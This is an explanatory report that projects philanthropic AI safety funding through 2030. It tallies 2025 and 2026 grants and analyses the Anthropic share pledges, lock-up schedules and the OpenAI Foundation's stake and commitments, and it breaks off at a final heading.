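# Projections of AI safety funding through 2030

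## What is being projected, and what was spent in 2025 and 2026

AI safety funding pays for technical research, evaluation of AI systems, policy work and the training of researchers, all aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In 2025 philanthropists granted between $0.2 billion and $0.6 billion for this work, depending on what one counts. For scale, Americans gave $617 billion to charity of all kinds that year.

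Projections of yearly funding through 2030 range from about the 2025 level to many billions of dollars. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) describes a scenario model in which yearly funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the AI teams at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, dozens of philanthropists want to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. That figure includes investments in companies as well as grants.

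Most of the expected new money is currently in shares of two companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its founders and many of its staff intend to give away part of their holdings. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large stake in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. This wealth can't pay researchers until someone sells the shares and grants the proceeds, so a projection of AI safety funding depends largely on guesses about how much of it will reach AI safety researchers, and when.

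### From wealth to yearly grants

A few terms describe the steps in between.

- Assets are the wealth a donor has set aside for giving; yearly grants are what the donor pays out in a year. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets.
- The payout rate is the share of those assets that a donor grants in a year. At 10%, Ransohoff's $370 billion produces about $37 billion a year for all causes, a calculation that appears in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.
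- A pledge is a donor's stated intention to give, which the donor may be free to revoke. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report, WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.
- A commitment is a sum that an organisation has said it will spend, with or without a timetable, and a payment is the money that actually leaves its account. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), one example is more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research: a single commitment in 2026, but only about $35 million a year in payments if the money goes out evenly.
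- A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity into which a donor gives irrevocably and from which the donor later recommends grants. An Anthropic employee who moves shares into an account at Daffy, one of the providers Anthropic works with, has made the gift, though no research group has yet received anything.
- The safety share is the fraction of a donor's grants that goes to AI safety rather than to health, poverty, animals or other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86% for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations. At Coefficient Giving the safety share for 2026 cannot be much above half, because TNW reports that about half of the year's $2 billion goes to global health charities.
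- Liquidity is how readily an owner can turn shares into cash. In February 2026, nine months before the listing, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported.
- A lock-up is a period after a stock market listing in which insiders may not sell some or all of their shares. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of theirs until spring 2027.

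If donors with $370 billion in assets gave away 10% of that each year, about 13.5% of their giving would have to go to AI safety to supply $5 billion a year. If they gave away 5%, the share would have to be 27%.

The headline figures for all causes also have less independent support than they appear to. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, accepts Ransohoff's figures as rough orders of magnitude and speaks of perhaps $400 billion in assets. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites Berger for a yearly flow of about $40 billion. But TNW traces that number to Ransohoff's model, so it is not a separate estimate.

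### What belongs in the count

This count includes philanthropic grants and government spending. It excludes what AI companies spend on safety internally, mainly because outsiders have little data to measure it. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, relied on a rough estimate of how many people the companies employ in safety roles. Even a full staff list would not give a clear total, because training that stops a model from giving dangerous instructions also makes the model easier to sell, and it is hard to say whether that training counts as safety or product spending. The companies' internal spending is also not open to applications from outside research groups.

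Company gifts to outside researchers are harder to count as funding. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years for AI safety and security research in the UK. About $50 million a year would make Nvidia a large donor by the field's standards, but the gift is computing time at Nvidia's own valuation, and the table in the main tally of funders excludes it.

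Much AI philanthropy also falls outside the definition. Ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, launched Humanity AI in October 2025 with $500 million over five years for democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to eWeek's *Humanity AI Pledges $500M to Put People at Center of AI Revolution* (2025). Only the security strand, which includes holding AI developers to high standards, comes close to work on preventing severe harm. Counting the whole initiative would add about $100 million a year, equal to nearly a fifth of the larger total for 2025.

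### The totals for 2025 and 2026

Manifund, a platform where researchers post funding proposals in public, keeps the main tally. The 1 November edition of its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what thirteen philanthropic funders each gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The totals are about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, not including government money.

The summer edition gave almost the same sums, about $0.55 billion and $1.8 billion, but the agreement is partly luck, because later changes to the figures for individual funders largely offset one another. In July the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimated that Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, would give about $350 million in 2026. That was double the rise in Longview's published lifetime total between the new year and June, from $89 million to $266 million. By November the figure was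 $200 million, based on Longview's hiring materials. Over the same months the figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from a planned $20–40 million to $64 million, and the Astralis Foundation, new to the table, added $100 million.

PierreChuzeville's model starts from a much lower figure for 2025, $0.22 billion, which he labels "strict AI safety". A narrower scope must explain much of the gap. Coefficient Giving alone reports committing $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, so $0.22 billion cannot be a full count of grants as funders classify them. Manifund uses a broader figure for Coefficient, $409 million, which is the sum of the public grant lists of two funds, one of which accounts for $85 million and covers global catastrophic risks in general. Using Coefficient's own figure instead lowers Manifund's 2025 total to about $0.51 billion, though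 this may be too low because the $351 million may exclude Coefficient's AI policy grants.

Timing may explain some of the rest. In 2024, Coefficient committed $168 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million, and Longview directed less than $30 million. Together these come to a little under $240 million, which is close to the model's baseline for 2025. The baseline may therefore rest partly on older data, which are easy to use by accident because funders publish late. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which covers grants connected with the effective altruism movement, warns that figures for the latest year depend mostly on when each organisation files its reports. In November 2026, Coefficient's public database still lacked a $160 million grant that the organisation had announced in July.

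The better estimate of what philanthropists gave in 2025, under the funders' own definitions of AI safety, is $0.5–0.6 billion. The $0.22 billion figure is usable as a strict lower figure, but only if projections that start from it define 2030 funding just as strictly. If the 2030 figure instead includes everything donors call AI safety, the change in definition will appear as growth in funding.

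The 2026 total is softer than the 2025 one. Four of the thirteen rows, $650 million together, rest on targets or loose estimates:

- The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's extrapolation from about $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising in June, under a programme that also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people.
- Longview's $200 million is a target from a web page that Longview has since taken down.
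- The $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is the most it plans to give across all its causes, animal welfare included.
- Astralis wrote that it would "mobilize" about $100 million, which could mean raising the money rather than granting it.

Without these four rows the total is $1.2 billion, most of it from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving at one point expected to move around $1 billion in 2026 across AI and biosecurity combined. In September it reported being on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI work alone, plus over $150 million to biosecurity, so the larger estimate for AI now looks right.

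Much of this total is money committed rather than paid out. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in the whole of 2025, and some of the year's grants run over several years. Redwood's $70 million and a $68 million, three-year renewal for the research group Epoch AI add $138 million to the 2026 total, but the two groups would receive about $58 million a year between them if the money arrived evenly. By late September, the OpenAI Foundation had approved grant agreements worth more than $750 million across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million. Organisations probably had well below $1.85 billion to spend in 2026.

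Double counting matters less, though some funders on the list give to others. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes small grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its remaining money into a new joint round called Lightcone Commons. Even if all of BlueDot's $11 million came from Coefficient, the traceable overlaps come to about $16 million, under 1% of the total. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and about $5 million into Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient's $1 billion already includes this roughly $34 million, the total falls by a little under 2% more.

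Manifund's other tool, Trace, does not settle how much was spent each year. It lists individual grants, which totaled $2.8 billion when *Announcing Trace* introduced the database in August 2026 and $3.5 billion by 1 November. Both totals cover all years since the 2000s, and the increase includes both new grants and old ones that the compilers had just found. Manifund (2026) also cautions that AI does most of the sorting by cause, that the totals include guesses for funders who report nothing, and that the sources include the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

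### The growth that $5 billion would take

A target of $5 billion a year in 2030 gives a common yardstick. The yearly growth rate g that takes a starting amount S to $5 billion in n years is

g = (5 / S)^(1/n) − 1, with S in billions of dollars.

Funding would have to grow from $0.57 billion in 2025 to 8.8 times that amount in five years, or by about 54% a year.

| Starting point | Amount | Years to 2030 | Growth needed each year |
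|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, baseline from PierreChuzeville | $0.22 billion | 5 | 87% |
| 2025, all rows from Manifund | $0.57 billion | 5 | 54% |
| 2026, without the four softest rows | $1.2 billion | 4 | 43% |
| 2026, all rows | $1.85 billion | 4 | 28% |

The field has grown at similar rates before, but from a far smaller base. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and, for spending within effective altruism only, about $40 million for 2019. Growth from $40 million in 2019 to $0.57 billion in 2025 averages 56% a year. The 54% in the second row is close to that pace, though the comparison is rough because the 2019 and 2025 figures differ in scope. If the whole 2026 total is real, the growth rate needed from here is about half as high.

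Funding more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, according to Manifund's figures, but it would be a mistake to extrapolate from that growth. Coefficient Giving accounts for almost half of the increase. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted in July that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Part of the rise also comes from a deliberate decision to spend early. Coefficient Giving wants organisations to grow before a possible wave of new donations, and reasons that money is worth more to them now than in two years because they need time to hire and plan. The 2026 figures therefore include very little of the Anthropic wealth on which the larger projections depend.

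## Anthropic shares pledged to charity

Anthropic's founders, its employees and the company itself have pledged about 3 billion Anthropic shares to charity or other public purposes. At the 19 November 2026 listing price of $83, those shares are worth about $250 billion, more than 400 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. None of the pledged shares have to go to AI safety, and most of the people who pledged cannot transfer the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 or later.

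The shares fall into four pools.

| Pool | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $121.04 (close on 3 December) | What obliges the holder to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1.35 billion | $112 billion | $163 billion | Nothing binding |
| Employee pledges | about 240 million | $20 billion | $29 billion | A pledge, final only once the shares change hands |
| Company match | over 550 million | $46 billion | $67 billion | Anthropic owes it, but only if the employee gives |
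| Public Benefit Fund | almost 850 million | $71 billion | $103 billion | Anthropic owns the fund |
| Total | about 3 billion | about $250 billion | about $360 billion | |

The founders' share count is the Associated Press figure of $112 billion divided by $83 a share. The other three rows are based on UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report on Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a company files before going public. UA.News gives share counts for the fund and the match. The employees' count is TechCrunch's estimate of $23 billion in pledges divided by the share price it used, about $95. The $156 billion in the headline excludes the founders, and adding their $112 billion to it would combine values based on different share prices.

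When Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund, it said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the "public good", according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. The four pools total about 17% of all the shares that could exist after the listing, so the counts are probably close, though they may miss some pledges, such as any that employees have made since the end of September.

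### The listing and the share price

Anthropic and a few existing holders sold 980 million shares to the public for $81 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. A private placement brought the total to $107 billion, as Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported.

The price then swung widely. The stock opened at $111.50, closed its first day at about $97 and fell below $83 within a week. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a record of $122.18 on 3 December. The stock closed at $121.04 on the day of the record, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?* (2026). The same 3 billion shares were worth about $220 billion at the low and about $360 billion eight days later, so an estimate of the pledges' value is hard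 to interpret without the date and share price behind it.

Company valuations are a poor substitute for share counts here because they can include different sets of shares. CNA put Anthropic's market value on 3 December at roughly $1.63 trillion, only 9% above the $1.5 trillion at listing, although the share price had risen by almost half. The $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted valuation, which includes all shares that could exist once holders exercise options and convert notes, and at $83 a share it implies about 18 billion shares. The $1.63 trillion implies about 13.3 billion, close to the 13.2 billion that *Anthropic Aktie*, a German investors' article, lists as outstanding after the listing. On the larger count, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion at the 3 December close. Multiplying a founder's percentage stake by the wrong one of these valuations gives a result that is off by more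 than a quarter.

### The founders' pledge

If 1.35 billion shares are 80% of the seven co-founders' holdings, the co-founders together own about 1.69 billion, or an average of 241 million each. According to press reports of the filing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns 245 million.

Fortune (2026) and The New Indian Express describe the pledge as 80% of the founders' wealth, while the Associated Press report on the listing and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describe it as 80% of their equity. The difference could matter because a founder who sells shares, pays tax and then gives away 80% of what remains would give less than one who donates 80% of the shares. The $112 billion figure assumes the second method, which US tax law favours because donors who give appreciated shares directly to charity generally owe no capital gains tax on them.

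No charity has a legal claim on the pledged shares. Press reports say that the S-1 describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, so a founder could give less, later or not at all. The founders also choose the recipients. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one of them will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children, the Associated Press reported.

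Anthropic's seven founders have less need than founders elsewhere to keep their stock in order to retain control. They direct a single Class F share by majority vote, and The Straits Times reports that this share carries 50.1% of the voting power on key corporate matters. They should therefore lose little or no control by giving away ordinary shares.

The pledge has become so large because the share price has risen. *Anthropic Aktie* lists the price at each funding round, adjusted for a share split in September 2026. The values below are those prices multiplied by the 1.35 billion shares in the pledge today.

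| Date | Price per share | Value of 1.35 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, first investors | $0.26 | $0.35 billion |
| Early 2024 | $3.00 | $4 billion |
| Early 2025 | $5.61 | $7.6 billion |
| Late summer 2025 | $14.10 | $19 billion |
| Early 2026 | $25.91 | $35 billion |
| Early summer 2026 | $58.90 | $79 billion |
| Listing, 19 November 2026 | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| Close on 3 December 2026 | $121.04 | $163 billion |

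The older rows are approximate because the founders may have held more or fewer shares in earlier years. The row for early 2026 fits an estimate published that February, which put the pledge at $37.8 billion when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The valuation had reached $965 billion by June, when Fortune restated the pledge.

The February estimate puts the pledge at almost 10% of the company. Applying that share to the $1.5 trillion listing valuation gives $149 billion, which is a third too high. The pledged shares now make up about 7.5% of the fully diluted total, mostly because the number of Anthropic shares has grown since February. Projections from early 2026 that scale the pledge with the valuation need the same correction.

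### Employee pledges and the company match

Employees pledge shares to causes of their choice, and Anthropic adds three of its own shares for each one given by longer-serving staff and one for each given by newer hires. If a longer-serving employee donates 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the listing price, charities receive $33.2 million in total. The same donation from a newer hire brings them $16.6 million.

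Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges that employees made before 30 September 2026, according to a UA.News report on the company's S-1. TechCrunch put the match at about $53 billion and the employees' pledges at about $23 billion, a ratio of 2.3 to 1, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the 3-to-1 match.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the match, according to The New Indian Express, and the company employs about 5,300 people. The average participant would have pledged about 91,000 shares, worth $7.6 million at $83 a share, or $25 million with the match. The typical pledge is probably much smaller, because a few early employees likely hold much of the stock, and the total may include pledges from people who have since left.

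These pledges are a small part of what employees own. Non-founder staff and managers could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first trading day, and *Anthropic Aktie* puts that 10% at up to 315 million shares. The whole group would then hold about 3.15 billion shares, worth $261 billion at the listing price, and the pledges cover about 8% of them. The group also includes former employees and consultants, who may have no access to the match, so the pledged percentage among current staff could be higher. Pledging another 8% would add about $20 billion before any matching shares.

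The company must match a pledged gift only if the employee goes through with it. If a long-serving employee drops a pledge, charities lose four shares for every one the employee keeps. If employees kept a fifth of all the shares they pledged, spread evenly across old and new staff, the two pools would shrink by about $13 billion at $83.

Voting power gives employees another reason to pledge. According to the newsletter thezvi's reading of the S-1, employees receive Class E shares, which have no economic value but carry votes on special matters. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that employee has pledged to charity. Together, the founders and employees can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of Anthropic's directors.

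Anthropic pays its match in Class N shares, which have no voting rights but convert into ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them. A charity that receives them should therefore be able to sell them at about the market price.

Of the four pools, the employee pledges and the match look the most promising for AI safety. Together they are worth $66 billion at the listing price. TechCrunch interviewed employees and institutions and concluded that the money was likely to go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism. It didn't say what percentage would go to each, and groups linked to effective altruism also work on global health and animal welfare. Charities in those fields are already getting to know the donors. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that he had connected with a couple of Anthropic employees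 and that relationships with philanthropic advisers might matter more.

Some of the shares will also go first into donor-advised funds, so a research group may wait years for the money.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Before the listing, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into the new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At $83 a share, the fund's holding is worth $71 billion, more than the employee pledges and the match combined. The fund's almost 850 million shares are 5% of about 17 billion, not of the 18 billion implied by the listing valuation. Anthropic probably calculated the percentage before it issued new shares in the offering.

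Anthropic controls the fund. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that the company planned it as a wholly owned limited liability company instead of a charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Anthropic said this would let it give in more ways, from donations to established nonprofits to direct payments to groups of people. It also gives outsiders less assurance that the money will be distributed, because US law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets a year but sets no such minimum for a limited liability company. When it announced the fund, Anthropic had not disclosed the fund's detailed governance, its criteria for recipients or a timetable for distributing money.

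The fund holds Class N shares, so it won't vote in Anthropic's elections. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political contributions in any country. Some AI safety groups lobby for regulation, and they presumably could not get money from the fund for that work.

The fund's stated purpose is to increase the benefits of AI for humanity, and Anthropic's main example so far has been AI's effect on jobs. UA.News describes the fund's first announced commitment as $200 million to study AI's impact on workers, but Business Today and The New Indian Express, which covered the fund's announcement, describe the $200 million as money Anthropic had already committed. The amount is less than 0.3% of the fund's value at the listing price, and this research falls outside AI safety as funders usually define it.

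Anthropic's stated plans suggest that safety research will not be the fund's priority. The company already pays for its own research on AI safety and on interpretability, which studies how models arrive at their outputs. According to Business Today, Anthropic keeps that research in-house because it has commercial as well as public value, and intends the fund for other work. Safety research by outside groups could still qualify, but a cautious projection of AI safety funding should exclude the whole $71 billion until the fund makes safety grants.

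The fund could soon grow. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value. UA.News puts the first threshold at about $124.50 a share, and the 3 December close was less than 3% below that. A further 2% would be about 340 million shares on the pre-listing count, worth $42 billion at the threshold price. But Business Today notes that the board has discretion, and when Anthropic announced the plan it had not explained how it would calculate the milestones or whether it would cap the fund's stake.

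### When holders can sell or give away their shares

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages over a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the full schedule from the prospectus, and *Anthropic Aktie* gives dates and slightly updated share counts. The main steps are below. Smaller releases follow several of them, about two weeks apart.

| From | Who can sell or transfer | Maximum shares |
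|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Staff and directors other than founders, 10% of their holdings | 316 million |
| 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027, in four steps | Investors with less than 0.5% of the company | 1.3 billion |
| After the 2026 annual results, early in 2027 | Staff, another 35%, and other holders | 1.7 billion |
| After first-quarter results, or 17 May 2027 at the latest | Founders, up to 29% of their holdings, and other holders | 3 billion |
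| After third-quarter results, or 18 November 2027 at the latest | Founders and the largest investors, the rest | 1.9 billion |

The share counts are ceilings, and the prospectus does not predict how many shares holders will actually sell.

Most employees can sell the remaining 55% of their stock only under a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint reports that employees must set up these plans in a five-day window around the company's quarterly results. US rules then require a wait of at least 30 days before the first sale, which Anthropic is extending to 60 days for many employees. With a 60-day wait, an employee who sets up a plan in late January could first sell in late March, which fits the spring date that the Associated Press reported.

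The rules may not delay employee giving as much as they seem to. Staff as a group have pledged about 8% of their shares, and they can sell 45% once the annual results are out. If Anthropic treats gifts like sales in these windows, an employee who pledged 10% of their shares could give the full pledge early in 2027. Those who pledged half or more, probably early employees with a 3-to-1 match, would have to wait longer to give it all.

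The founders' pledge will take longer to produce any grants. Up to 29% of the founders' shares unlock by mid-May 2027, or about 490 million shares worth $41 billion at $83 each. Even if the founders gave all of these away, they would meet only 36% of the pledge. The other 860 million pledged shares stay locked until about November 2027, so 2028 is the first full year when the founders could give freely. Dario Amodei sold 3.4 million shares in the offering for about $280 million, a small amount compared with the pledge.

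Anyone who wants cash for their shares will also have to find buyers. The four pools hold about three times as many shares as Anthropic and its existing holders sold to the public in the company's listing, the largest on record. Charities that sell in 2027 will do so alongside investors who paid an average of $11.49 a share, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. Those investors would still make a large profit at half the listing price.

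### Early investors who fund AI safety

Some AI safety donors own stakes in Anthropic themselves because they invested early. The first investors paid the equivalent of $0.26 a share in 2021, so $1 million invested then was worth about $319 million at the listing price. The four pools do not include these holdings.

Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors, have already given away their Anthropic stake. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved it into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to the Associated Press. The nonprofit's name and the size of the stake are not public. Investors paid $5.61 to $14.10 a share in that year's funding rounds. If the nonprofit has kept the shares, they were worth roughly six to fifteen times that by the listing. The money may already support grants that Coefficient Giving has announced,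 so a projection that adds it as a separate source could count it twice.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was also among Anthropic's first investors, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. It is unclear how many shares he still holds, which affects when he can sell. Investors with more than 0.5% of the fully diluted shares, about 90 million shares or $7.5 billion at the listing price, face restrictions for up to a year. Smaller investors can start selling on 15 December 2026. If Tallinn is one of them, he could have cash to give five months before the founders can transfer any of their locked shares. Selling one million shares at $83 would raise $83 million, more than the $64 million that Manifund lists for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026.

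## The OpenAI Foundation's stake and its $25 billion commitment

The OpenAI Foundation owns a stake in OpenAI worth roughly $300 billion at the price investors were discussing in December 2026. That is somewhat more than the four Anthropic pools are worth at their listing price. The shares already belong to a charity, so no founder or employee can take them back. But the Foundation has committed only $25 billion so far, without a timetable. Two programmes will share that money, and AI safety is one part of one of them.

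### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it reorganised both. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the reorganisation closed, Microsoft held about 27%, and investors and current and former employees held the other 47%.

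The Foundation's shares are ordinary stock. Its control over the company comes from separate voting and governance rights, which let it appoint every director and replace them at any time. It could therefore probably sell many of its shares without losing control.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, which gives it more shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant is therefore very unlikely to pay for any grants by 2030, but it does raise the headline value of the Foundation's assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which listed $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025.

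Investors have put a much higher price on OpenAI since then.

| Date | Value of OpenAI | Stake at 26% | Stake at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, restructuring | $500 billion | $130 billion | |
| Spring 2026 | about $850 billion | $220 billion | $190 billion |
| September 2026, price OpenAI hoped for | $1.4 trillion | $364 billion | $308 billion |
| December 2026, funding round | $1.25 trillion | $325 billion | $275 billion |

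The last column allows for dilution. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), a Brazilian summary of Financial Times reporting. If those investors received new shares at a valuation of about $850 billion, including the new money, they own about 14% of the company and the Foundation's stake has fallen from 26% to about 22%. In October, La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026), citing the company, put the stake at around a quarter, between those two figures. A fair estimate of the stake's value in December 2026 is $275–325 billion, provided that investors do buy shares at the $1.25 trillion valuation.

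### The stake, the commitment and the one-year plan

The value of the stake is easy to confuse with two much smaller sums, both of which concern spending.

The OpenAI Foundation made its $25 billion commitment in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), board chair Bret Taylor's announcement of the restructuring. The commitment covers health research, in a programme now called Life Sciences and Curing Diseases, and "technical solutions to AI resilience". Taylor gave no end date and no split between the two. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the AI resilience programme, wrote only that the Foundation expected to invest the money "in the years ahead". If OpenAI is valued at $1.25 trillion, $25 billion is 8–9% of the Foundation's stake. The Foundation describes the commitment as initial, so it may add more.

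In March 2026, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) set out a plan to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes. Some of this money counts towards the $25 billion commitment, so adding the two figures would count it twice. The grants for jobs and communities are not part of that commitment.

Press coverage has also sometimes confused the purposes. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) ties the whole $1 billion to jobs in its headline, although the article itself lists health research and other programmes. In September, OpenAI the company made a separate $1 billion commitment, which includes no grant money from the Foundation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* describes subsidised access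 to the company's own cybersecurity tools, with training and technical support.

### Turning the shares into cash

The Foundation could get cash for its shares through a stock market listing, a private sale or a loan.

A listing would open the largest market for the Foundation's shares. OpenAI said on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). The company had planned to list before the end of the year, but Exame reports that it is now working towards the first half of 2027. OpenAI's finances could delay the listing further. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a republished Wall Street Journal story, put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter.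 A listing would probably also bring a lock-up. If the Foundation had to wait a year, as Anthropic's founders must for most of their shares, it could not sell freely until the first half of 2028.

A private sale could happen sooner, but the Foundation would be looking for buyers at the same time as OpenAI. In September the company hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had lowered its goal to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and extended the deadline, but had not closed the round. Money raised by issuing new shares goes to OpenAI, so the Foundation would receive cash only if it sold some of its own shares.

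Borrowing is the least certain way for the Foundation to raise money. OpenAI plans to raise debt despite having no credit rating from the main agencies, but that money would also go to the company. The Foundation could take out its own loan if a lender accepted unlisted shares as security. It does not appear to have announced a loan or a sale of shares.

The nonprofit entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand but has since paid out several hundred million dollars. Neither Taylor nor Zaremba explains where the rest of the money came from.

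Current grants require the Foundation to sell very little of its stake, since $1 billion is less than 0.4% of it. Spending $5 billion a year would mean selling only 1.5–1.8% of the stake annually, but $5 billion is a quarter of what OpenAI was struggling to raise in December.

### Grants approved and paid so far

The Foundation was a minor donor until recently. OpenAI's nonprofit listed $51 million in expenses in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019, the year the for-profit subsidiary began. Beaty reports that it granted $7.6 million in 2024. In 2025 it granted about $41 million, almost all in small grants to community groups.

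These are the main announcements since the restructuring:

| Programme | Amount and status | Within the $25 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences and Curing Diseases | $100 million, first grants announced in April 2026 | Yes |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million, close to final by June 2026 | Yes |
| Jobs and Economic Futures | $250 million, set aside in May 2026 | No |
| People-First AI Fund, first $50 million | $40.5 million in December 2025 and $9.5 million in spring 2026 | No |
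| People-First AI Fund, second $50 million | 163 recipients named in October 2026 | No |

The People-First AI Fund supports local nonprofits that use AI or want to learn about it, and none of the grants described here are for AI safety. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the December 2025 grants went to 208 organisations, and that the later $9.5 million went mainly to health groups, with one grant for training local journalists. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists legal aid offices, a jazz workshop and local newsrooms among the recipients of the second $50 million.

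The announcements for 2026 add up to about $540 million. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the tax filing, puts approvals at $1 billion over the past eight months, with several hundred million dollars paid out. The Foundation has therefore met its one-year target early if approvals count, though its payments still fall short. The table omits about $460 million of the approvals, or more if the jobs programme has not yet chosen recipients for all of its $250 million.

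### How much of AI resilience is AI safety

AI resilience initially covered three areas: biosecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on children and young people. Zaremba's essay added cybersecurity. Some of these areas fit the usual definition of AI safety much better than others.

- Model safety fits it fully. Zaremba wants to fund independent institutions that evaluate models, public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely, and research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend.
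- Cybersecurity fits in part. Much of the money should go to organisations that cannot afford strong defences against AI-assisted attacks. Some will go to preparing for new security problems that more advanced AI could create.
- Biosecurity is also a partial fit. AI could help someone design a pathogen, but protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection also work against natural outbreaks. Coefficient Giving reports its biosecurity grants separately from its AI grants.
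- Research on how AI affects children's learning, relationships and development falls outside the definition.

Zaremba does not say how the $130 million divides between these areas. If each received a quarter, model safety would get about $33 million. Adding cybersecurity would bring the total to $65 million, and adding biosecurity would bring it to about $98 million.

With the same equal split, $63 million of Manifund's $250 million estimate for 2026 would qualify as AI safety funding if only model safety counts, and $188 million if everything except the work on young people counts. The programme may have grown faster than Manifund expected, because some of the $460 million in other approvals could belong to it. Until the Foundation publishes a breakdown, a projection should treat $250 million as an estimate for AI resilience and use a lower figure for AI safety.

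### What $25 billion could provide each year

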